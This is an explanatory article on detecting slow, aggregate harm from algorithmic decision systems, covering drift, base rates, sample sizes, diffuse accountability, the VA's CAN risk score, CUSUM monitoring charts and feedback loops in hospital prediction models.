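# Detecting slow aggregate harm from AI decision systems that no one owns

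## What slow aggregate harm is and why reviewing single decisions misses it

Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use software to sort very large numbers of people. A decision system is any software that scores, ranks, approves or refuses people or cases, such as loan applicants, job candidates or benefit claims. It may act alone or advise a member of staff, and it may follow rules that someone wrote by hand or patterns that it extracted from past cases, as in machine learning. The vendor is the organization that builds the system and the deployer is the one that uses it on people, though a large bank or ministry can be both.

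Slow aggregate harm from AI decision systems builds up without a single striking event and becomes visible only when someone counts many decisions together. Other fields have long had routines for similar problems. Drug regulators monitor medicines for harmful effects after they are approved for sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Banks use model risk management to list, test and monitor their quantitative models and assign responsibility for them.

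An accident is easier to notice because it has a date and a place. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the collision prompts an inquiry. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that involve AI, consists largely of such events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, discusses cases that do not fit, including harms that spread across thousands of people and are "potentially unobservable at the individual level". One difficult case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families were wrongly accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not say exactly when the algorithm entered the process. They also could not say when the harm ended, because many children had gone into foster care. This case shows that aggregate harm can be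 severe for a single family, since "aggregate" refers only to how the pattern is detected.

Slow aggregate harm also differs from a single wrong decision. An appeal can correct that decision, but it leaves the system's error rate unchanged. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a fault in the system, but an accumulation of similar reports may. Finally, slow aggregate harm differs from deliberate discrimination because it can arise without anyone intending to discriminate. An investigator who looks only for a motive may therefore find none and wrongly close the case.

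### Drift, disparate impact and compounding error

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the outcomes it predicts, or in the relation between them, that makes the system perform differently. Suppose a lender's scoring system counts a recent change of address as a sign of risk. If rents rise and reliable tenants start moving more often, the lender will reject more and more applicants who would have repaid, even though nobody has changed the software.

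Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention a group produces a markedly worse rate of outcomes for that group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a warehouse company's screening tool might reject applicants with an employment gap of more than a year. The rule is the same for everyone, but it would shut out far more mothers than fathers.

A compounding error is one that produces further errors because it becomes an input to later decisions or part of later training data. For example, an insurer's system wrongly flags a claimant for suspected fraud. The flag stays on file, a second system reads it and raises the claimant's premium, and engineers then use the same file to train next year's version of the first system.

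A reviewer reading a single file usually checks whether the decision followed the rule, given what the file contains. Every rejection at the warehouse company and every refusal by the lender passes that test. When the fault is in the rule itself, or in a record the decision relies on, each file is in order and reading more of them doesn't help. Even if a reviewer could recognize every wrong decision on sight, the numbers would still be a serious obstacle.

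### A rise from 2% to 3%

A hypothetical housing office receives 100,000 applications for a rent subsidy each year. A decision system refuses the applicants it classes as ineligible. Of all the applicants, 10,000 are actually ineligible. This 10% share is the base rate, which is how common the predicted condition is among everyone the system assesses. One year the system begins to make more mistakes.

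| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible and refused (true positives) | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Eligible but refused (false positives) | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Ineligible but approved (false negatives) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Eligible and approved (true negatives) | 88,000 | 87,000 |

A "positive" is a case that the system flags, which here means a refusal. Wrongful refusals, the false positives, rise from 2% of all decisions to 3%, so 1,000 more people a year lose a subsidy they are entitled to. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who turn out to have the predicted outcome, falls from 75% (6,000 of 8,000 refusals) to 67% (6,000 of 9,000).

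Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. If only 5% of applicants were ineligible, and the system's error rates for eligible and ineligible applicants were the same as before the change, it would make 3,000 correct refusals and about 2,100 wrongful ones. Positive predictive value would drop to 59%, even though the system was no worse at telling the two groups apart.

The office employs a reviewer who reads 50 files a month, drawn at random from all decisions, and never misjudges one. On average, the reviewer will find 1 wrongful refusal a month before the change and 1.5 after it. The monthly count varies too much by chance to reveal a difference that small. About 26% of monthly samples contain two or more wrongful refusals before the system gets worse, and 22% contain none afterward.

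How many files it takes to tell the two rates apart depends on the mistakes that the reviewer is prepared to risk. Let the reviewer accept a 5% chance of announcing a rise when the rate is still 2% (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of noticing a real rise to 3% (the power). The test is one-sided, because it looks only for an increase. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistical handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then gives:

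N = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / 0.01]² ≈ 1,398 files

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance, and 0.01 is the difference between the two rates. At 50 files a month, 1,398 files take 28 months. An optional correction that NIST describes adds 100 files and two months. By the 28th month, the office has wrongly refused about 2,300 more people than usual.

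These assumptions favour the reviewer. They treat the old rate of 2% as known exactly. If the reviewer had to estimate it from files too, the standard comparison of two samples would require about 3,000 files from each period, or five years of reading on either side of the change. The assumptions also treat the rise as sudden, when a gradual rise over two years would take longer to detect. And they ignore how the extra refusals are distributed. If all 1,000 went to a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, that group's rate would rise from 2% to 12%, yet the reviewer would see only about five of its files a month. Statistical tests for disparities between groups address this, provided that somebody has recorded each applicant's group.

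Reviewing only refusals would shorten the wait. Among refusals, the wrongful share rises from a quarter to a third, and the same test takes about 180 files, or less than four months. But someone must already suspect the refusals, and a reviewer who reads only those will never see the ineligible applicants the system approves. Counting every decision would be faster still, since the system makes 1,400 of them in about five days.

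Detection would be faster if anyone knew at once which decisions were wrong. Outcome delay is the time between a decision and the point when someone can know whether it was correct. An appeal may take months, and a borrower may default years after signing. For some errors the delay never ends. If a bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid the loan, it doesn't learn of its mistake because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of trustworthy correct answers among the barriers to monitoring and cites research reporting that such answers are often late, costly or unavailable.

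A manager unwilling to wait 28 months could use a cruder rule and investigate after any month in which the 50 files contain three or more wrongful refusals. Once the system has got worse, this rule triggers an investigation after about five months on average. While the system is working as usual, it also triggers a false alarm roughly every 13 months. With a threshold of four, false alarms come less than once in four years, but the average wait for a true alarm grows to 16 months. Any monitoring method involves this trade-off between false alarms and late alarms, including control charts, which plot results over time against limits fixed in advance. An alarm is a signal, meaning a pattern in reports or outcome data that is strong enough to justify investigation but is not yet proof of cause.

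False alarms waste investigators' time and can also cause "alert fatigue." *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, describes how practitioners trust the monitoring less after repeated alerts that lead to nothing, and how some teams ignore it or switch it off.

### The problem of many hands

The housing office could have avoided much of this if its system had had an owner, meaning a named person or unit with access to the system's results, a duty to check them, and the authority to change or stop the system. Many decision systems have no owner, usually because of how organizations divide the work.

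Suppose the wrongful refusals rose because a company that supplies payroll records started reporting irregular hours in a new format. The supplier's records are accurate and it has kept to its contract. The vendor, whose software uses the records to judge eligibility, hears nothing about appeals. Managers at the housing office see that refusals have risen from 8,000 to 9,000 and assume that ineligible claims have increased. The office has 200 front-line clerks, and each handles on average five more wrongful refusals a year than before, far too few to stand out among the usual complaints.

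In a 1996 paper on accountability in a computerized society, Helen Nissenbaum described the general difficulty as the problem of many hands, in which it may not be obvious who should answer for a harm that many people contributed to. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, restates the four levels of her original analysis. Within a software company, no one person is responsible for every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules and borrow others from outside. The resulting program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable, and on hardware, which may also be at fault. Machine learning involves more people, since one group may choose the data, another train the model and a third monitor it after release. Bias that enters with the data can grow in the later stages.

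Nissenbaum wrote mainly about people within organizations and the components they took from others. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends the problem to chains of separate organizations linked by data flows. Typically no participant controls the whole chain, and each may understand little about companies even one or two steps away. A bias in a shared service passes into every product that relies on it, and the deployer may first learn of it from an unexpected result. Drawing on this line of research, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that participants also tend to accept responsibility only for the components they directly control.

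Knowledge is divided in much the same way as control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's developer knows its limitations but not how others will use it, while the organization using it knows the use but may not know the limitations. The paper gives several reasons why warnings are not passed on: companies keep what they know confidential, they do not realize that they have created a risk, or the risk comes from combining parts that work well separately. The payroll records are an example of this last kind of risk.

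These papers reason from how the work is structured and do not measure how often that structure leaves harm unowned. They also do not conclude that nobody can be held to account. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through such a chain as a technical challenge that people can meet. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated organization that uses the system and give the others a share according to their contribution, knowledge and control. Both papers mainly address who should answer for a harm. Deciding who should do the counting is a smaller matter, and the housing office could settle it without first establishing whether the supplier, the vendor or its own managers were at fault.

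### Failing to see, to look and to act

When slow aggregate harm lasts for years, it matters for the remedy whether nobody could see it, nobody looked, or nobody acted.

Nobody can see the harm if no person or organization holds the records that would reveal it. The housing office would be in this position if it kept no record of how appeals ended. Complaints sometimes make up for missing records. Dai and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after its release, because so many users had posted examples of the same bad behaviour. But an applicant with one refusal letter has nothing to compare it with. The remedy is to create the missing records or combine those that different organizations hold.

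If the records existed and someone had access to them, the harm went unnoticed because no one did the count. The law does not always require anyone to count. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) examines the European Union's AI Act and finds that it requires little monitoring by the deployers of "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses that call for special safeguards. Deployers must passively observe the system and suspend it when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise, but they need not implement the oversight measures that the vendor has to specify. Vendors must report serious incidents where they can establish a causal link to the system. If wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 3%, there is no obvious incident to report, and finding the cause would take an investigation that no one has had reason to start.

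The remaining possibility is that someone counted and reported the result, but the system kept running unchanged. At one of the workshops behind the NIST report, a participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. An analyst at the housing office may report to a manager who cannot change the vendor's software, while the vendor may consider the choice of payroll data the office's responsibility. Even a manager with full authority may hesitate, because suspending the system would return 100,000 applications a year to the clerks.

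An owner, as defined above, has the ability to see harm and the duty and authority to address it, all of which are missing in these failures. Whether naming an owner works in practice has to be settled by evidence, some of which comes from hospitals. In any particular case, it is hardest to tell an organization that could not see the harm from one that did not look, because the second has every reason to claim afterwards that it could not have seen it. Investigators can check this by establishing which records existed on a given date and who was entitled to open them.

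## A risk score for US veterans that grew less accurate

The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces, built its own software to identify patients who may soon need hospital care. The VA was therefore both vendor and deployer, and it could check the software's results against its own records of which patients later went into hospital or died. Even so, the software's positive predictive value fell by more than a fifth, and over five years passed between the first data that could have revealed the fall and the study that reported it.

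The software, called the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, ranks veterans in VA primary care by risk each week, on a scale from 0 to 99. According to *Automated EHR score to predict COVID-19 outcomes*, the VA developed it to help primary care teams find high-risk patients and direct resources to them. Its inputs include diagnoses, vital signs, medicines, laboratory results and past health care use. Version 2.5 is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into the probability that a patient will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Several VA offices treat a score of 90 or more as high risk.

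A single flag gives a clinician no reason to suspect that the score has become less accurate, because most flagged patients stay alive and out of hospital even when it works as intended. A nurse following 50 flagged patients would have seen about 41 do so at the start of the period and about 43 at the end.

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used nationwide data to check the score's accuracy. They took one score per patient from each December between 2016 and 2020 and checked outcomes through the following March, for a total of 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million veterans. Among patients scoring 90 or more, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, which is the share of patients without the outcome whom the system flags anyway, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. That rise added an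 estimated 18,288 false positives in the final year, roughly 4% of that year's total of about 470,000.

The VA trained version 2.5 on records from 2016 but didn't put it into use until January 2019. The researchers recalculated scores for the earlier years with the original formula, so no clinician had acted on the first three sets. The starting year was also the training year, and models often do better on their training data than on new patients. That alone could have produced a decline, but the researchers found no significant drift in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores.

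| December of score | Patients with the outcome | Average predicted risk | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 3.7% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 3.8% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 3.9% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 3.7% | 48% | 14.3% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the system flags. Some figures in the last two columns come directly from the study, and the others are calculated from its yearly counts.

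The decline also affected a measure of the VA's own performance. Several VA offices track how many high-risk veterans receive a visit for palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. The share who did stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but the share of false positives among them rose from 61% to 69%. In the HMP Global Learning Network interview *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Ravi Parikh, the study's senior author and a VA oncologist, warned that policymakers could take such a measure as evidence of stable care when the group of patients it covered had changed. He added that palliative care can benefit patients who are not close to death. A false positive here may waste a scarce appointment, which is a much milder harm than wrongly losing a rent subsidy.

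### Three types of drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual classification of drift. Here, x is a patient's inputs and y is the outcome.

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, p(x), while patients with given inputs keep the same risk. The patients might become older on average, for instance, while the risk at each age stays the same.
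- Label shift is a change in how often the outcome occurs, p(y), while the patients who have it look the same as before, and so do those who don't. Flu is more common in winter, but its symptoms are the same all year.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y | x). A new treatment might keep many heart-failure patients at home who would once have needed a hospital bed.

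In practice these changes often occur together. Kolla and colleagues found the first two kinds. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly, mostly measures of health care use (such as office visits, telehealth and hospital stays), laboratory results and vital signs. Most of these shifts occurred between the 2019 and 2020 scores. The outcome also became less common. The researchers did not measure changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, which they list as a limitation.

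The researchers' own experiment gives little support to their view that the shifted inputs contributed significantly to the drift. When they retrained the model on the 2016 records without those inputs, first leaving out all of them and then one category at a time, performance declined just as much. They suggest that many inputs with little individual influence had a large effect together. The fall in the outcome itself is a simpler explanation.

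### Did the model change, or the world?

Since the score is a ranking, a threshold of 90 always selects about a tenth of patients, however healthy or ill they are as a group. Positive predictive value then depends on only two other quantities:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × outcome frequency / 0.10

For the 2016 scores this gives 0.484 × 0.0376 / 0.10, or 18.2%. With the same sensitivity and the 2020 outcome frequency, it gives 0.484 × 0.0297 / 0.10, or 14.4%. The lower frequency accounts for about 3.8 points of the 4-percentage-point drop and, by the same reasoning, about 17,300 of the 18,288 additional false positives. This is the same base-rate effect as in the housing office example.

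The formula also explains why removing inputs didn't help. With outcomes at 2.97%, keeping the model's original positive predictive value would have required raising its sensitivity from 48% to 61%, much higher than it had ever been.

The model still ranked patients about as well as before. Kolla and colleagues found that its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, remained stable. But its predictions of risk became too high. In 2020 the average prediction of 3.7% implied about 203,000 hospital stays or deaths, and about 163,000 occurred. Monitoring average scores would not have revealed the problem, because the average was the same as in 2016, but comparing predictions with outcomes would have.

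If only the mix of patients had changed, and the model had stayed accurate for each kind of patient, its average prediction would have fallen along with the outcomes. It didn't, so patients with similar inputs probably had fewer recorded outcomes than before. That would be a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which the study did not measure.

Kolla and colleagues associate the decline mainly with the COVID-19 pandemic, but the dates only partly fit this explanation. Positive predictive value fell most between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, by 2.7 points. The study compares 2016 with 2018, 2019 with 2020, and 2016 with 2020, but not 2018 with 2019. The 90-day outcome period for the December 2019 scores ended in late March 2020. Even if all hospital admissions had stopped on 13 March, when the United States declared a national emergency, the halt would have affected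 less than a fifth of that period. Recorded outcomes fell by about a fifth over the full 90 days, and admissions did not stop completely, so some of the fall probably has another cause.

One possible explanation is that veterans were going to other hospitals. *Health Care Access Expansions and Use of Veterans Affairs and Other Hospitals* found that veterans used VA hospitals less and community hospitals more as their access to outside care widened. The paper predicted that the 2018 MISSION Act would strengthen the trend. If the VA's outcome data missed some of those stays, the score could have appeared to get worse even though patients were as ill as ever. Kolla and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they mention data quality among the reasons an outcome rate can change.

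The remedy depends on the cause. If fewer veterans needed hospital care, the VA could flag a smaller group and keep the formula. If records were missing, it would have to find them before judging the model. Recalibration, which rescales predicted risks, would correct the probabilities but leave every percentile score unchanged, because patients would stay in the same order.

Because the CAN score flagged a fixed tenth of veterans, it also lacked a warning sign available in other systems, a surge in the number of alerts. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, describe a sepsis-detection model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic, after which its users temporarily disabled it.

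### How a CUSUM chart detects a fall from 18% to 14%

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries weak evidence forward from one case to the next, whereas a reviewer who checks cases in fixed batches starts again with each batch. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023) give the version for yes-or-no outcomes in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*. It works as follows for the veterans' score.

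The analyst first chooses an acceptable positive predictive value, here 18%, and a lower value worth detecting, here 14%. For each flagged patient, the analyst then divides the probability of the patient's result at the 14% rate by its probability at the 18% rate, and takes the logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result favours one rate over the other.

- A patient without the outcome adds ln(0.86 / 0.82) = 0.048.
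- A patient with the outcome adds ln(0.14 / 0.18) = −0.251.

The chart keeps a running total, S, and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative:

S after this patient = max(0, S before + this patient's number)

Without the floor at zero, a long run of good results would push the total below zero, and a later deterioration would take longer to detect. The chart gives an alarm when the total passes a limit chosen in advance.

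While the true rate is 18%, the average patient changes the total by 0.82 × 0.0476 − 0.18 × 0.2513 = −0.0062, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once the rate is 14%, the average change becomes 0.86 × 0.0476 − 0.14 × 0.2513 = 0.0058, and the total climbs. At that pace, it would reach a limit of 5 after 5 / 0.0058, or about 870 patients. The average for a chart starting at zero is nearer 700, because the total cannot fall below zero. False alarms occur about once in 25,000 flagged patients.

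Gomon and colleagues describe two common ways to choose the limit. An analyst can fix the average time between false alarms, for example at five years, or cap the share of well-performing hospitals that will trigger an alarm within such a period. Either way, to use the formula, someone must know the acceptable rate and have named the deterioration to look for.

Waiting for outcomes adds a further delay. The VA can't record that a patient stayed out of hospital for 90 days until the 90 days are over, so all 870 patients must have completed that period. Other charts in the paper use the timing of events and can be updated at any time. Such a chart could compare the number of hospital stays so far with the number expected by that day, which would shorten the delay here.

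CUSUM charts have also worked on real medical data. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) applied one to a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery, using records from many hospitals. The chart gave an alarm during the pandemic when the researchers left the calculator's formula unchanged. Continual retraining kept the calculator's predictions accurate.

### National and local detection

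One national run of the CAN score flags about 549,000 patients. The 870 needed for an alarm are about 0.16% of them.

At this scale a limit of 5 is too low, because a single run includes enough patients for about 20 false alarms. Raising the limit to 15 would reduce false alarms to fewer than one in a thousand runs, and a real fall to 14% would still trigger an alarm after about 2,400 patients. These figures are too optimistic because they treat each result as independent. Consecutive weekly runs contain mostly the same people, and a bad flu season affects all of them at once.

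A small clinic would need years to collect 870 results. Suppose it has 1,000 veterans, 100 of whom have a score of 90 or more. If it counts each flagged patient's result once every 90 days, it collects about 400 results a year and needs more than two years to reach 870. If it uses one score per patient per year, as Kolla and colleagues did, it needs almost nine. Many of the patients will be the same each time, so the true wait is probably longer.

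Pooling the data solves the shortage of patients but can hide where a problem is. If the score stopped working at a hospital with 1% of the flagged patients, national positive predictive value would fall by less than 0.2 points. Pooling can also hide problems within groups of patients. Davis and colleagues built models of complications after surgery from 2013 VA records and tracked their performance over 1.6 million operations in the next ten years. Gaps in performance between Black and white patients, and between women and men, changed over time. Updating the models for the population as a whole sometimes closed these gaps and sometimes widened them. Women accounted for only 9% of the operations, so estimates for them were less certain.

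An organization can run charts for every hospital and group alongside the national one, but more charts produce more false alarms. If each of 100 local charts has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the organization can expect five a year.

Pooling also requires hospitals to share some information. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a platform that analyses chest X-ray software inside each hospital network and sends only summary results to a central dashboard. They ran it on past images at two British hospital organizations and concluded that such monitoring was feasible. Some of them work for the company behind the platform. The platform's CUSUM charts track how often the software reports a finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, and no one has to establish whether the finding was correct. Such a chart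 would have been little use for the CAN score, which flags the same share of patients every week. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one site's data too late, so they could report these charts only for the other site.

### Testing for a decline in performance

Dolin and colleagues argue that health organizations should treat monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, because current checks are sporadic and often begin only after clinicians have noticed a problem. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. This is a position paper, and they list several unsolved problems with their approach.

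In their scheme, analysts first test whether the data have changed, then whether performance has declined, and finally which patients are affected. The test for a decline compares two hypotheses:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  
H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the system's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest decline that the organization is prepared to tolerate.

Suppose the VA had set the tolerance τ at 2 percentage points of positive predictive value. With more than half a million flagged patients in each year, the standard error of the difference, a measure of its chance variation, is about 0.07 points, so a fall of 4 points exceeds the tolerance by more than 25 standard errors. The tolerance is useful because, with this much data, even a trivial fall of 0.2 points would be statistically significant. For the clinic with 100 flagged patients in each period, the standard error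 is about 5 points and the test is almost uninformative. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, analysts would need about 1,050 flagged patients from each period if they tolerated no decline, and about 4,200 if they tolerated a decline of 2 points.

A test designed for one comparison produces too many false alarms if analysts repeat it every month, a problem familiar from drug surveillance. Gomon and colleagues advise against monitoring hospitals through repeated snapshots for this reason. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, instead use a sequential test, which sets the risk of a false alarm for the whole period. They also show that choosing what to test involves a compromise. Average positive predictive value is easy to interpret but can stay level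 while one group's results worsen. Testing each group separately is stricter but needs more data and a correction for the number of tests. The strictest test checks whether predictions are overconfident for any kind of patient. It can react fastest, but an alarm may concern a very small group or a fault that was there from the beginning. All three tests can mislead if extra care keeps flagged patients out of hospital, because a useful score will then look less accurate.

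These performance tests need labelled outcomes, meaning cases for which someone has established the correct answer. Dolin and colleagues suggest using an earlier outcome as a substitute, such as results after 30 days instead of 90, or asking staff to label only the most informative cases. They acknowledge that a substitute may become less reliable over time.

Inputs are available immediately, and Parikh recommends monitoring them as an early warning, mentioning missing laboratory results and the use of telehealth. For the CAN score, though, most of the input shifts came after the largest fall in positive predictive value.

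Input alarms can also sound when a system is performing well. Williams, Sinha and colleagues trained a model to predict admissions using emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on the following six years (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, 2026). The population stability index showed a strong shift in the reasons for patients' visits in all but one quarter, but performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. The AUC was a poor measure of this deterioration. It averaged 0.875 over the six years, higher than the 0.860 in training, while the average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.4. Retraining the model every six months reduced that error to about 4 beds.

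Conversely, a classifier can deteriorate without a detectable shift in its most important inputs, as *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found when it simulated one for mental health. A monitor that used outcomes detected the problem soon after it began when outcomes were available immediately. With delays of months to years, which the paper considers realistic for mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

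To avoid the wait, some software estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates are usually too optimistic when the relation between inputs and outcome changes. The CAN score's average prediction hardly changed between 2016 and 2020, so this method would probably have missed most of the decline.

The VA could have checked the December 2019 scores against outcomes by April 2020, because the 90 days had passed for every patient by then. Positive predictive value had already fallen to 15.7%. Kolla and colleagues did their analysis between January 2023 and December 2024 and published it in August 2025, more than five years after the December 2019 scores. Waiting for outcomes accounts for three months of that time. Kolla and colleagues do not report whether anyone at the VA had made the comparison earlier.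 Parikh said in the interview that organizations too often correct an algorithm only after a retrospective study reveals the problem.

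## Hospital models that distort each other's data

The usual remedy for a model that has become less accurate is to retrain it on newer records. Retraining can make the model even less accurate if it has already influenced the care that those records describe. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated this compounding error using the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US hospital systems.

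A hospital model can become less accurate even when each step in the process looks like good medicine. Suppose a model warns that a patient will probably develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The doctor stops a drug that strains the kidneys, and the injury never happens. The patient's record now contains the blood results that triggered the warning, followed by a healthy outcome. Unless someone noted that the warning led to the treatment, the record looks the same as one from a false alarm. A model retrained on many such records underestimates the danger of those blood results and stops warning about them. Vaid and colleagues call the changed outcome a "label inversion". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the whole cycle an outcome feedback loop.

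Suppose 1,000 patients enter intensive care in a year, and 100 of them would develop kidney injury under ordinary care. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The rows below differ only in how well the extra care works.

| Share of the 80 injuries prevented | Injuries among 200 flagged | Injuries among 800 not flagged | Measured positive predictive value | Measured sensitivity |
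|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| A quarter | 60 | 20 | 30% | 75% |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 20% | 67% |
| Three quarters | 20 | 20 | 10% | 50% |

In the last row, the hospital has avoided 60 injuries and the model appears to be wrong about nine in ten flagged patients, even though it flagged the same patients in every row.

Suppose the hospital prevents half of the 80 injuries and retrains the model on that year's records alone. The flagged patients then appear to have a 20% risk instead of 40%. If doctors give extra care only when the predicted risk is above 30%, these patients no longer receive it, and injuries rise from 60 to 100. The next retraining restores the warnings, and the cycle repeats.

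When doctors adjust care by degrees, the predictions may settle instead. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A model could settle on a prediction of 30%, which prompts milder treatment and leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The prediction is then correct, but the patient is three times as likely to fall ill as with full treatment.

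### Three simulated scenarios

The records came from a Boston hospital and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York, and none was later than January 2020. Vaid and colleagues changed some recorded outcomes to mimic the effect of a model in use. To simulate 5% of correct warnings preventing a death, for instance, they changed 5% of the correctly flagged patients from dead to alive. They tried rates between 5% and 75%. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), and agree with the published ranges in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

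Each time the researchers trained the model, they reset its threshold so that it caught 90% of deaths. The damage therefore appears mainly as lower specificity, which is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged.

In the first scenario, a hospital repeatedly retrains a model that predicts death. The researchers divided the Boston records into ten equal periods of a little over a year and retrained the model after each one. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining reduced specificity from 44% to 27%, raising false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The published paper's losses of 9% to 39% are relative, so this 17-point drop counts as 39% of the original 44%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining.

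Two features of the design may have enlarged this loss. First, the researchers assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model classed as safe, so they changed the outcomes of 1% of the survivors in that group to death. If one patient in ten dies, this alters about four records per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the successful warnings do. Deaths among apparently safe patients are especially damaging to a model that must catch 90% of all deaths. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining impairs a model even without neglect. Second, they left the altered outcomes in place when they evaluated each new version, so part of the loss may come from the measurement, as in the table above.

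In the second scenario, Mount Sinai's doctors use a model that warns of kidney injury, and the hospital later trains a new model, not yet in use, to predict death. Since kidney injury can be fatal, preventing it also prevents some deaths. The new model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When 5% of the kidney warnings succeeded, only 18 of the deaths became survivals, but the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58%. When 50% succeeded, 185 deaths became survivals and specificity fell to 54%. The published relative losses in specificity are 8% to 15%. The area under the curve fell from 0.86 to no lower than 0.83, so a team that watched only this measure could easily have missed the problem.

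In the third scenario, both models run at once. If a doctor acts on one model's prediction and the patient's condition changes, the other model's prediction is out of date. Vaid and colleagues class that second prediction as invalid and count it against the model's accuracy. When doctors acted on 10% of warnings, about one prediction in 200 became invalid. When they acted on 75%, 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the death predictions became invalid, and accuracy fell by 25% and 28% respectively. Because the falls in accuracy are so close to the shares of invalid predictions, most of the fall probably comes from counting those predictions as errors. The scenario measures how often treatment makes a prediction outdated, but not how often the outdated prediction would have misled a doctor.

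### Falling accuracy can mean success

The third row of the table has 40 injuries among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest. A second hospital could have the same figures because only 60 of its patients were going to develop kidney injury and the extra care had no effect. The first hospital should keep its model, while the second has a less accurate model and an ineffective treatment. Nobody could tell the two hospitals apart from predictions and outcomes alone. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that models that prompt the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy, which could lead clinicians to abandon them.

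Sensitivity can partly show whether successful care explains a model's apparent decline. If extra care prevents events among flagged patients, that group will account for a smaller share of the remaining events, as the last column shows. The veterans' risk score lost positive predictive value but not sensitivity, so successful care for flagged veterans is unlikely to explain its decline. A fall in sensitivity would have been inconclusive, since either successful care or a worse model could cause it.

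Steady accuracy doesn't show that a model is safe either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and it treats only the patients with the best prospects. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model distinguishes patients with short and long survival even better than before.

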